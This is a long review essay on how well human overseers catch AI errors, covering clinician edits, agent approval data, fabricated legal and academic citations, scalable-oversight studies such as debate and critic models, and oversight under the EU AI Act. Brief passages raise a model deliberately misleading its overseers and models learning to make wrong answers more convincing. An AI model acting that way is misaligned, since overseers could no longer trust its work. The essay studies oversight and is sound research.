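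Edits leave a clearer trace. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live trials nearly always needed to edit the drafts before sending them. Researchers often measure these changes by edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that separate the draft from the final text. This measure gives little weight to some of the most important corrections. Changing a dose from 50 mg to 5 mg deletes one character, while a friendlier greeting may change thirty. JUCM's *Clinicians Rewrite Vast Majority of AI-Drafted Portal Messages* reports that such drafts can be too long or lack follow-up questions, as well as contain inaccurate details, so a rewrite may not correct an error. Some physicians in the simulation by Biro and co-workers edited a flawed draft but left its error in, and a draft that a clinician sends unchanged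 may have contained no error.

### Approvals, interruptions and questions

Companies that run AI models have far larger records. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, by default asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Users approve 93% of these requests, according to the newsletter Resilient Cyber. Like any agreement rate, this number does not show whether the rejected actions were the harmful ones.

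According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, frequent requests lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Many users stop approving individual actions altogether. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions.

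Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and intervening when necessary. The records fit that explanation, but also others. People who must approve every action can stop the agent by refusing, so they have less need to interrupt it. Anthropic adds that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which would require more human input.

Many interruptions have nothing to do with a mistake. In a sample of 500,000, users interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases. In 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. If the 32% applied to experienced users, they would interrupt to inform or correct the agent in about 3% of turns, whereas the developers in Baumann and colleagues' study objected after about 46% of prompts. The two groups differ, but much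 of the gap probably arises because people usually object after the agent has finished. Counting interruptions therefore misses most of the oversight that developers described to Dhanorkar and colleagues, which happened mainly before the agent started and after it stopped.

Anthropic also examined almost a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. Some human involvement appeared in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Claude classified the actions, and a manual check showed that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so both figures are upper bounds on the involvement visible in the data. But a customer's staff may also review the work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

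Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) looked for signs of checking in 9,830 ordinary chats with Claude from one week in January 2026. In about 12% of them, Claude produced something such as code, a document or an interactive tool. Users gave more instructions in these chats than in the others, but were less likely to point out missing context (by 5.2 percentage points), check facts (3.7 points) or question Claude's reasoning (3.1 points). A polished product may have made them less critical, or they may have checked it outside the chat, by testing the code or showing the document to a colleague. The sample included only conversations with several exchanges, so it excluded people who copied the first answer and left, whether or not they checked it.

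### Joining reports, records and known errors

Reported checking can be common while detection is poor, because the two measure different steps:

Share of errors detected = share of wrong outputs checked × share of those checks that reveal the error

In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants made an extra check in 92% of the cases with a silent defect. About 46% of those checks led them to recognise the defect, so they detected roughly 42% of the defects this way. Surveys give at best a rough idea of how often people check. Even Kelley and colleagues' 75% is a share of people, not of outputs, and someone who checks one answer in ten could truthfully say "sometimes".

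People may also check less than they say. When Kim and colleagues included links with a fictional assistant's answers, 189 of 308 participants never opened one. These participants had less at stake than someone sending a document to a client, and some may have relied on what they already knew, so the result doesn't prove that survey respondents exaggerate.

A better study would collect, for the same outputs, what people say they checked, what the software recorded, and whether each output was right. *Looks Fine to Me* did this in a laboratory, so it could show that participants' sense of how thoroughly they had checked was a better guide to missed defects than their confidence was.

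A workplace study could randomly sample AI drafts, including those that staff approved without changes. Software would record edits and which sources were opened. Soon after finishing each draft, the employee would report what they had compared it with, so that phone calls and checks from memory were also recorded. Specialists who didn't know what the employee had done would then compare both the original draft and the final version with the source documents. If 5% of drafts were wrong, a sample of 1,200 would include about 60 wrong ones.

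Such a study could separate an employee who never opened the source from one who opened it and misread it. It could also measure false alarms, since most of the drafts would be correct. Asking people about checking may make them check more, so the researchers should question only a randomly chosen half of the employees and compare how many errors each half corrected. They should also track each draft after the first employee finishes with it, because a colleague may catch an error that the employee missed or add a new one.

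## How errors reach finished work

Tracking each draft from the model to its last reader would show how many errors each check removed and how many it added. A simple formula combines these two counts.

### A formula for the errors that remain

Five quantities determine the error rate after one person has reviewed a model's work:

- e, the model's error rate
- d, the chance that the reviewer detects an error
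- r, the chance that the reviewer repairs a detected error correctly
- f, the false-alarm rate
- h, the chance that a false alarm spoils a right item

Final error rate = e(1 − dr) + (1 − e)fh

The first part covers model errors that remain because the reviewer missed them or fixed them incorrectly. The second part covers correct items that the reviewer changed to incorrect ones.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 statements and 10% are wrong. The reviewer detects 60% of the errors and correctly repairs 85% of those, which fixes 51 of the 100 errors and leaves 49. The reviewer also objects to 5% of the 900 correct statements and makes 30% of those wrong, which adds 13.5 errors on average. The final error rate is 6.25%.

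If this reviewer repaired every detected error correctly, the rate would fall only to 5.35%. If they detected every error but repaired them no better than before, it would fall to 2.85%. Helping this reviewer find errors would therefore lower the rate much more than helping them fix errors.

Review lowers the error rate only if e exceeds fh ÷ (fh + dr), which is 2.9% in this example. If the model were wrong 2% of the time, the same reviewer would remove about 10 errors from 1,000 statements and add about 15. In practice the five quantities don't stay fixed, because rarer errors or a more suspicious reviewer can change both d and f. The formula also counts every error equally, so a review that removes ten dangerous errors and adds fifteen trivial ones would look like a failure.

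### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose a second person with the same rates reviews the first person's version. If the two reviewers miss errors independently of each other, 24 of the model's 100 errors remain.

But the two reviewers may miss the same errors. Suppose neither can detect the 40 errors that the first reviewer missed, perhaps because they are plausible figures and both reviewers judge figures by eye, but both detect every other error. The second reviewer can then correct only the nine errors that the first repaired badly and those that the first introduced.

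| Per 1,000 statements | One reviewer | Two with unrelated misses | Two with the same blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's errors remaining | 49 | 24 | 41 |
| Errors that reviewers added | 13.5 | 21 | 16 |
| Final error rate | 6.25% | 4.5% | 5.7% |

A second reviewer adds little by reading the same page if both reviewers lack the same evidence. If the second reviewer also opens the source document, they can catch errors that the first had no way to see.

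### Invented cases in court filings

A lawyer can find out whether a cited case exists by looking it up, which takes no legal judgement. In *Mata v. Avianca*, two lawyers filed a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. The judge sanctioned them in 2023, writing that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). The lawyers did not catch the error before filing because they had not confirmed that the cases were real.

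Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of legal decisions that deal with such material. Some entries show errors getting past the people who decide cases.

A judge who accepts a lawyer's citations without opening them can miss the same errors the lawyer missed. The database lists both the prosecutor and the judge in *Payne v. State* as users of AI, and records two invented cases and two misrepresented ones. Georgia's Supreme Court vacated the trial court's order in May 2026. A month earlier, a Quebec court had annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on authorities that did not exist.

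In other cases, people failed to correct errors that someone had already pointed out. Masnick (2026), in *ai hallucinations*, describes lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a US campaign group, whose corrected brief contained more fake cases. Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, reports that a Delaware lawyer removed the quotation marks from invented quotations but left the false legal claims in place. Better detection of the original error would not have been enough in either case.

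*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin had identified 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. The quarterly count fell from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better models. Lawyers may also be checking more, and the latest figures may rise as more decisions come to light.

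### Invented references in research papers

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tracked invented references through two stages of scientific publishing. They searched scholarly databases for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Some real references always fail to match, so the team counted only failures above the rate from before LLMs became common. They estimate that four large collections of papers gained 146,932 invented references in 2025, assuming that the trend up to August continued.

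The first stage was moderation at arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before peer review. An estimated 78.8% of invented references got through. Moderators don't audit reference lists, so they probably stopped the rest because papers with invented references tended to have other faults.

The second stage was journal publication. Zhao and colleagues traced the published versions of 2,241 biology preprints that had unmatched references and found that 85.3% of the invented references were still there. Authors may have cut some of the other 14.7% for unrelated reasons, so dr in the formula was at most about 0.15.

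Peer reviewers have little chance of noticing one invented reference in a long list. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined 17,842 papers from major language-processing conferences. They found invented references in 20 papers from 2024 and 275 from 2025. About two-thirds of these papers had only one or two suspicious references, while a typical paper cited about 39 works. Sakai and colleagues argue that only a reviewer who knows the cited topic well is likely to notice them.

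A paper's authors could check its references more easily, but they may not know the literature either. Zhao and colleagues report that last authors on arXiv papers with invented references had published 62.1% fewer earlier papers than last authors on comparable papers.

A separate audit of biomedical papers, led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, found the same upward trend but far fewer invented references. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that the share of papers with at least one invented reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. The audit found 4,046 invented references over more than three years, while Zhao and colleagues estimate about twice as many in the same biomedical archive for August 2025 alone.

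Different methods may explain much of the gap. According to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), Topaz's team verified only references with a standard identifier, about 97 million of 126 million. The audit would miss any invented reference without an identifier. Zhao and colleagues included such references in their estimate, but they assumed that only LLMs raised the number of unmatched titles.

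Few of these errors are corrected after publication. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the flagged papers remained uncorrected, and HealthDay quotes Topaz as saying that other papers already cite some of the invented works. Zhao and colleagues also found that Google Scholar lists a growing number of invented works because papers have cited them. An author who checks a reference there may therefore wrongly conclude that it exists.

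### A consultancy report that needed two corrections

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations commissioned the consultancy Deloitte to review the computer system behind its welfare compliance rules. The report, published in July 2025, cited academic papers that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment.

The errors first got past Deloitte, which admitted in a letter of apology that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). The department could also have caught them, but in an email of 1 July it gave itself until the end of the next day to make its last comments (DEWR, 2025). That left little time to look up the references in a 237-page report, although staff may have read earlier drafts.

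An outside reader detected the errors. Fortune (2025) reports that Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, alerted the media. Rudge knew the field, but a general reader would have had to search for each source.

Correcting the report was a slow process. HRD's *Deloitte's AI mess just got worse* reports that Deloitte at first assured the department that the problems were confined to footnotes and references, without disclosing that generative AI had caused them. Deloitte acknowledged the use of AI in a revised version in October and agreed to refund part of its fee. According to DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), the department replaced that version with another corrected one in February 2026.

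Deloitte maintained that the October changes did not affect the report's findings or recommendations (Fortune, 2025). This may be true if the findings rested on the firm's examination of the system. But DEWR (2025) warned Deloitte in a letter that the citation errors risked undermining the report's substance and credibility. A reader who finds one invented source has reason to doubt the others, even if most are sound.

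### Why incident counts give no rate

Cases like these also appear in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI. Ibrahim and colleagues used three LLMs to classify 1,339 incidents involving all kinds of AI from 2015 to 2025. They counted an incident as overreliance only if all three models classified it that way, which gave 147 incidents, or 11%.

One of the researchers then classified 100 of the incidents without seeing the models' labels and agreed with the models on 78. The kappa was 0.53, which indicates moderate agreement. Ibrahim and colleagues say they drew half of the 100 incidents from those the models had labelled as overreliance, but in their results the share with that label is 37%. They recommend using the labels only to describe broad trends.

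Even with perfect labels, the database could not show how often people overrely on AI, because it doesn't record how many wrong outputs people encountered, including those they caught before any harm occurred. It also leaves out errors that nobody noticed or reported. The 11% is a share of reported incidents, so more reports about deepfakes would lower it even if people checked AI outputs no more carefully.

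Charlotin's count has the same limitation. It covers only cases in which a court addressed the problem, not all filings written with AI, so a fall could mean that models invent fewer cases, that lawyers catch more of them or that judges mention them less often. Tests of the tools can estimate their error rate. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues in which leading legal research tools gave invented or false information 17% to 33% of the time, but that figure doesn't show how many of the errors reach a court. The audits of research papers come closer to measuring how often errors reach finished work, because they examined references whether or not anyone had complained about them.

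### Dictated notes that two people checked

Review can remove most errors under the right conditions. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI note-taking in healthcare, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. These figures come from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018), where they are the percentages of notes that contained at least one such error.

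Zhou and colleagues examined 217 notes that doctors at two US health systems dictated in 2016. Speech-recognition software turned each recording into text, a professional transcriptionist edited the text, and the doctor reviewed and signed it. The researchers compared all three versions with their own careful transcription of the recording. They counted an error as clinically significant if it could plausibly change the note's meaning and so affect the patient's care.

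| Version | Notes with a clinically significant error | Clinically significant errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 138 (63.6%) | 468 | 8,161 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 | 461 |
| After the physician | 17 (7.8%) | 21 | 328 |

The transcriptionists reduced the number of clinically significant errors by 91%, and the physicians then reduced the remainder by about half. These are net reductions, since either group could also have introduced errors.

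The transcriptionists were well placed to catch errors because editing the text was their job and they could check it against the recording. Many of the errors were also obvious. For example, the software turned "follow up in 3 to 5" days into "neck veins are evaluated". The errors they left were harder to catch or more specialised. Errors involving clinical information made up 15.8% of all errors before editing and 26.9% after.

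The physicians had dictated the notes themselves, but some apparently signed them without reading closely. Transcriptionists marked words they could not make out so that the physician could fill them in. Sixteen signed notes still contained these marks, so the gaps had been detected but not repaired. In three of these notes, the missing word was clinically significant. In another note, the software dropped the instruction to take oxycodone, an opioid, only as needed, and both reviewers missed the omission.

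These results may not carry over to notes written by LLMs, which are more fluent and so offer fewer obvious clues to errors. O'Kane and colleagues cite research that found invented content in 1.47% of the sentences in AI-written notes, while 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts contained relevant information that the notes left out. These omissions are especially easy to miss. The physicians who reviewed AI-drafted patient messages in the simulation described earlier had no transcriptionist to check the text first, and over a third of them sent any given flawed draft unedited.

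### Errors that stay with the person

People can also keep making a model's errors after they stop using it. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), Vicente and Matute gave people a simulated medical classification task, which some did with help from an AI that made systematic errors. Those who had the AI's help continued to make its errors when they later worked without it.

The experiments described earlier on judging a defendant's guilt and remembering a filmed accident found related effects. One experiment measured a learned rule, while the others measured a single judgement or memory, and none of them shows how long such effects last in professional work.

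If the effect occurs at work, it weakens the second review. An employee who learned a task from a model may have acquired its blind spots, and would then miss the same errors when checking the model's output or a colleague's. An organisation could test for this by giving employees the kinds of cases the model gets wrong, without showing them its answers, and comparing their results with those of people who have never used it.

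## What the evidence means for overseeing more capable AI

Many rules and plans for using AI depend on a person who reviews its work and stops whatever is wrong. The studies of human error give reason to doubt that this will keep working as models improve:

1. People miss many errors that they could have found.
2. More capable models make fewer errors, and the remaining errors are harder to see.
3. Their work costs more to check.
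4. Human review alone will therefore catch a falling share of serious errors.

### Testing the premises

The first premise is well supported for people who review AI drafts as part of another job. Physicians missed about two-thirds of the errors planted in replies to patients, and programmers fixed 39% of the hidden defects in an agent's code. The premise has less support for people whose main job is checking and who have separate evidence to check against. Transcriptionists who could compare dictated notes with the recording removed 91% of the clinically significant errors.

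Better models make fewer errors on a given task, but it is less certain that the remaining errors are harder to see. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) had twelve AI reviewers check code that describes computer chips. Some bugs were ones that LLMs had made on their own, and others were ones that researchers had planted by making one small change to correct code. In 504 reviews of each kind, the reviewers missed 28 LLM bugs and 9 planted ones, perhaps because a model's own bug sits in code that it generated to look right. The reviewers were models, so this is only indirect evidence about people. The study also compared two kinds of bug rather than weaker and stronger models.

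*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study of four games between overseers and the systems they oversee. In that study, every method of oversight succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

Whether the third premise holds depends on the kind of work. A day of an agent's work takes longer to check than a paragraph, but harder work is not always harder to check. For example, a difficult sudoku may take an hour to solve and a minute to check.

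Even if all three premises hold, catching a smaller share of errors does not necessarily mean more harm, because a more reliable model makes fewer errors. If the error rate falls from 10% to 1% while the share caught falls from 60% to 20%, the rate of uncaught errors falls from 4% to 0.8%, a fifth of what it was. The better model therefore does less damage unless people give it more than five times as much work, or tasks in which an error does more than five times as much harm. This reply also assumes that errors come from a lack of ability. A model that deliberately misled its overseers would not necessarily do so less often as it became more capable.

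Another reply is that laboratory tasks differ from real oversight. Most participants judge single answers in a few minutes with little at stake, while an overseer at work may have weeks, colleagues and the power to switch the system off. But the overseer may also have less time for each output and less reason to expect an error. The argument applies most strongly to a person who reviews finished work alone, so the next question is how much the result would change if that person had help.

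### Evaluators who know less than the model

"Scalable oversight" refers to methods of supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. To test such a method, researchers need questions that the evaluators can't answer but whose answers the researchers know. In one design, called sandwiching, non-experts answer questions with a model's help, and experts decide which answers are right. If the non-experts come close to the experts, the same method might work on questions that no expert can answer.

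In an encouraging early test by Bowman and co-workers in 2022, people who could chat with an unreliable model outperformed both the model and people working alone. But when Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) re-analysed the data in *Confirmation bias*, they found that on factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Participants overall may have done well mainly by answering what they knew and accepting the model's answer to everything else. That strategy stops working once the model knows everything the person knows.

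Recchia and colleagues chose questions that few participants could answer, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. In their first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, chatted with an older OpenAI model and answered again. When asked directly, the model had answered three of each person's four questions correctly. Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by accepting the model's direct answers.

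We can also estimate from the published figures how many errors people caught. They answered correctly in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's direct answer was wrong (38%), but did not answer correctly in about 18% of the cases where it was right. Compared with accepting every answer, they avoided 72 errors and added about 100. This would do less harm overall only if a missed error were more than about 1.4 times as harmful as a false alarm.

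Even the 38% overstates people's ability to detect errors. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model gave the right answer during the chat. In 12 others, participants apparently selected an answer by mistake, already knew it, looked elsewhere or learned nothing useful. In the remaining 40 cases, or 21% of the model's errors, people found contradictions in what the model told them or pieced together the answer. A model that contradicted itself less often would give people fewer clues that it was wrong.

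The second study gave people far better conditions. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers researched 48 questions online, spending about 20 minutes per question, after seeing GPT-4's answer. Half also received a list of questions from GPT-4 to guide their research. Accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it, while GPT-4's own answers were right 75% of the time. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions would help a non-expert, so better guidance might have improved accuracy.

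After doing their research, participants became more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident whenever they found support for any of GPT-4's claims. A wrong answer can contain many true statements, and confirming those does not show that its conclusion is right. Some participants earned an extra $15 for each right answer, so a lack of motivation is unlikely to explain the result.

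### Models that help people find errors

Researchers can train a model to point out flaws instead of leaving people to question it. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to critique summaries, to help people find flaws they would otherwise miss. McAleese and colleagues did the same for computer code in 2024. According to *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), their critic models caught more bugs than unaided people but also invented some. People working with a critic model reported fewer invented bugs than the model did alone.

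Newer AI reviewers find many of the bugs that people find. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested them on bugs that developers confirmed and fixed. With five comments per proposed change, the best reviewer caught 79.6% of the bugs that people found before accepting the code and 64.2% of those they found later. These figures leave out bugs that nobody found.

A high catch rate can come with many false alarms. The chip-code reviewers caught about 94% of natural bugs but rejected 22% of correct designs. If only 2% of designs were wrong, about 11 of every 12 rejections would be mistaken, and a person would have to separate those from the real bugs.

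In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) divided the work between people and AI by the AI's confidence instead. They built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, and tested it on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. The fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of several people. But on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using people's answers for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

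When the AI also showed people the search results and evidence it had found, accuracy rose to 91.3%. Showing its explanation, confidence and verdict made people rely on it too much. As people gained practice, evidence alone stopped helping, and the more leading kinds of assistance lowered their accuracy. An organisation that tested such a tool only on new staff could therefore misjudge its long-term value.

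This division of labour also leaves the AI's confident mistakes uncorrected. The fact-checker made about 236 errors, of which about 111 were among the 280 sentences sent to people. The other 125, more than half, were in sentences that nobody reviewed. An organisation that used this method would also need to send people a random sample of the confident answers to learn how often they were wrong.

All these methods, and much of a model's training, depend on how well people can judge the model's work. If developers reward answers that people approve of, a model can learn to make wrong answers more convincing.

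### Debate between models

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Irving and co-workers, writing in 2018, hoped that a false claim would be harder to defend than to expose. In 2024, Khan and co-workers had models debate questions about a text that the judge could not see. Judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. When a single model advised the judge instead, and argued for the wrong answer half the time, more persuasive models made judges less accurate. Later experiments without a hidden text had mixed results, so the advantage of debate may have depended on hiding the text.

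*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested people with strong prior beliefs about COVID-19, 34 with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, on whether they could judge if claims about the disease were true. In each session, a participant questioned either two GPT-4o debaters or a single GPT-4o adviser. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a session with the adviser.

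The results for participants with mainstream beliefs show where the difference came from. These rates are calculated from the published shares of sessions.

| Participants with mainstream beliefs | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong first answers corrected | 42% | 43% |
| Right first answers abandoned | 36% | 13% |

Debate helped people correct their own mistakes no more than the adviser did, but it led them to give up far fewer right answers. The sceptics' final accuracy was 69.0% after debate and 64.3% with the adviser, a difference that could be due to chance.

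Across both groups, participants rejected the adviser's position in 86 of the 230 sessions where it was wrong (37%) and in 35 of the 218 where it was right (16%). Recchia and colleagues' first study found almost the same rates with different questions and models. Both pairs of rates give a discernment (d′) of about 0.6 or 0.7, so people had only a limited ability to tell when the model was wrong. A debate has no equivalent catch rate because it has no single output for the judge to accept or reject.

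The comparison also favours debate, because the adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time. If people had responded the same way to an adviser that was right about 70% of the time, they would have matched the debate's 70.1%. Recchia and colleagues recommend a tougher comparison, with an adviser that argues for its own answer. In 2025 they knew of no published test in which human judges using another method had beaten such an adviser based on a leading model.

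A newer experiment by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used much stronger debaters. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate but fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with a single adviser. The gain is less impressive than it sounds because the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing. The percentages also imply that the group had only about 92 members, so its final score could be due to luck.

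Combining several judges' votes after a debate, weighted by their confidence, gave the highest accuracy, 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate before giving a final answer did not help. People who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone. An organisation could use low confidence to decide which cases need an expert, although about a quarter of the confident judgements would still be wrong.

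### Independent judgements, tests and proofs

People who see a model's answer first can no longer provide an independent opinion. In Recchia and colleagues' second study, GPT-4 was right on 75% of questions, and ten people who researched them without seeing its answers were right on 73%. If their mistakes were unrelated, a person and GPT-4 would agree on about 62% of questions, and 89% of those shared answers would be right. An overseer could accept the shared answers and investigate the rest. The tiebreaker method described earlier works similarly, and both miss errors that the person and the model share.

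Two models may share those errors more often than a model and a person do. *PROBE* (2026) sorted software bugs into 33 types and found that different AI agents reported a similar mix of types, while the bugs that human maintainers had fixed followed a different pattern. The maintainers concentrated on visible failures and on programs that did not behave as described, while the agents more often found logic errors that made a program subtly wrong. A person may therefore add more to an AI reviewer's work than another AI would, even if the person finds fewer bugs overall.

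Tests provide evidence that doesn't depend on a model's account of its own work. But a test covers only the cases someone chose, and programmers missed hidden defects in an agent's code mainly because they chose cases badly. If the model also writes the tests, it may leave out the same cases it overlooked in the program.

A machine-checked proof can cover every case. Mathematicians or AI agents write the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program checks each logical step. As Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* explains, a Lean proof must include even the trivial steps that a proof for human readers would skip. Someone relying on the result does not have to follow those steps or trust whoever wrote them.

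In October 2026, the company Axiom Math published a proof in Lean of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which is about 15,000 pages long. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days and produced about 43.1 million lines of code. A person reading one line per second without a break would need more than 16 months to read all of it.

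The work also exposed errors in the published mathematics. Most were minor, but 34 departures from the published record were noteworthy, and the most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cook (2026) writes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem is true but its proof was wrong. Here, a computer checked work that would have overwhelmed human reviewers, contrary to the third premise.

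Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement matches what mathematicians meant. Under the classification, every finite simple group belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. If the code defined "sporadic" as "any finite simple group outside the families", the theorem would be true by definition, and Lean would accept a proof of a few lines that revealed nothing about groups. A person must therefore read the final statement and the definitions it depends on. That is far less work than reading the whole proof, but it requires someone who understands group theory.

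The same problem arises throughout such a project. Han (2026), in the newspaper *China Science Daily*, reports on a team led from Tsinghua University that formalised part of the classification by August 2026. The team names faithfulness to the original texts as one of its four main difficulties, and its system stops at doubtful items and passes them to people.

Formal proof is less useful when nobody can state precisely what counts as a good result. A programmer can formally define a sorted list, but no one has a formal definition of a safe and helpful reply to a worried patient.

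### Conditions for effective oversight

An overseer who finds an error can still fail to prevent harm. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, a team that includes Markus Langer, argue that an overseer can reliably reduce risk only under four conditions:

- **Causal power:** the overseer can change what the system does or what follows from it.
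- **Epistemic access:** the overseer knows enough about the situation to see the risk and choose a remedy.
- **Self-control:** the overseer can decide on an action and carry it out, which includes staying attentive.
- **Fitting intentions:** the overseer wants to reduce the risk.

The experiments mostly measure the second condition, whether people can know that an answer is wrong. Participants could usually reject an answer, and rewards gave some of them a reason to try, but they often lacked the evidence or knowledge to recognise the error. Reminding staff of their responsibility addresses their intentions but does not give them that evidence or knowledge. Time pressure can weaken both knowledge and self-control, because a reviewer with two minutes cannot open the sources or think for long.

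*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) turns such conditions into a framework with two main activities. Monitoring means observing a system's behaviour and comparing it with a standard, such as a performance threshold or a legal rule. Intervention means acting on what monitoring reveals, for example by correcting an output, stopping a process or retraining the system.

The framework also divides these activities among three layers. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct an AI-written report on one patient (real-time oversight). A developer might examine results from many patients and retrain the system (systemic oversight). A compliance officer might require retraining based on patient reports (compliance oversight). Most experiments on human error test only the first layer, so they don't show how well all three work together.

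Systemic oversight is especially useful against errors that a model repeats. All 27 car buyers who received the wrong cargo figure missed it, but one auditor who compared the model's answers with the manufacturer's figures could have found the error for everyone. Rare and varied errors are harder to find this way, because an audit sample may contain none of them.

Overseers also need to know what their job is. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), people who had to oversee an AI grader mostly tried to grade every test themselves and compare the results, which provides an independent judgement but saves no work. Participants later proposed focusing on cases where they expected the AI to do badly, such as unusual answers. *READY or Not* (2026) similarly treats supervision as a limited resource that organisations must allocate, and warns that compulsory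 oversight can give false assurance if reviewers cannot do the checking.

### Automation bias in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including some used in education, asylum and criminal proceedings. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, and under Article 26 the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary skills (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*).

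Article 14(4)(b) also requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of their possible tendency to rely too much on the system's output, which it calls automation bias. As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, it is the first EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly.

The experiments suggest that people can rely too much on an AI even when they know it makes mistakes. Recchia and colleagues told participants that the model was right most of the time but not always, and the participants still became more confident in its wrong answers. The physicians with 20 hours of AI training also did worse when the advice they received contained planted errors. Laux and Ruschemeier add that the Act's duty to make overseers aware of automation bias falls on providers, although much of the bias comes from workload and other conditions that the employer controls. The duty is also hard to enforce,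 because proving that an overseer relied too much on a system often requires knowing what the right decision would have been. They propose that the technical standards accompanying the Act refer to current research on the bias.

These duties do not apply to high-risk systems yet. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that Regulation 2026/1744 postponed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for standalone systems in the Act's list of high-risk uses. The deadline for high-risk systems built into regulated products is August 2028. The amendment did not change the oversight duties themselves for standalone systems. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) criticises the 2026 changes as mostly cosmetic and says they mainly bought the EU time. Researchers could use the delay to find out which forms of oversight work.

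### What would show that an overseer is effective

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. To measure that, researchers must compare results with and without the overseer on the same kind of work. They should also compare the overseer with a rule of accepting everything, which was more accurate than the participants in Recchia and colleagues' first study. If some errors matter more than others, researchers should measure harm instead of counting wrong answers.

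An overseer who stops bad work has succeeded, even if nothing gets finished. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), which tested an AI system for social science research, counted a run as a contained failure rather than a failed run when the human lead investigator refused to approve a paper because of a design flaw. Researchers also need to report how much sound work the overseer stopped, since an overseer who rejected everything would contain every failure.

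Proving that an overseer rarely misses serious errors takes many trials. If an overseer catches every one of n errors, the highest miss rate consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, is roughly:

Highest plausible miss rate = 3 ÷ n

An overseer who catches all 60 errors in a test might still miss 5% of errors in the long run. Showing that the miss rate is below 1% would take about 300 errors with no misses, and the result would apply only to the kinds of errors tested. The test should also mix the errors with enough correct work to resemble the job, since people may miss more errors when errors are rare.

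The trial should continue until the overseer's intervention has taken effect. If an overseer reports a dangerous instruction after the agent has already carried it out, the overseer has detected the error without preventing it. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, that overseer had knowledge but no causal power.

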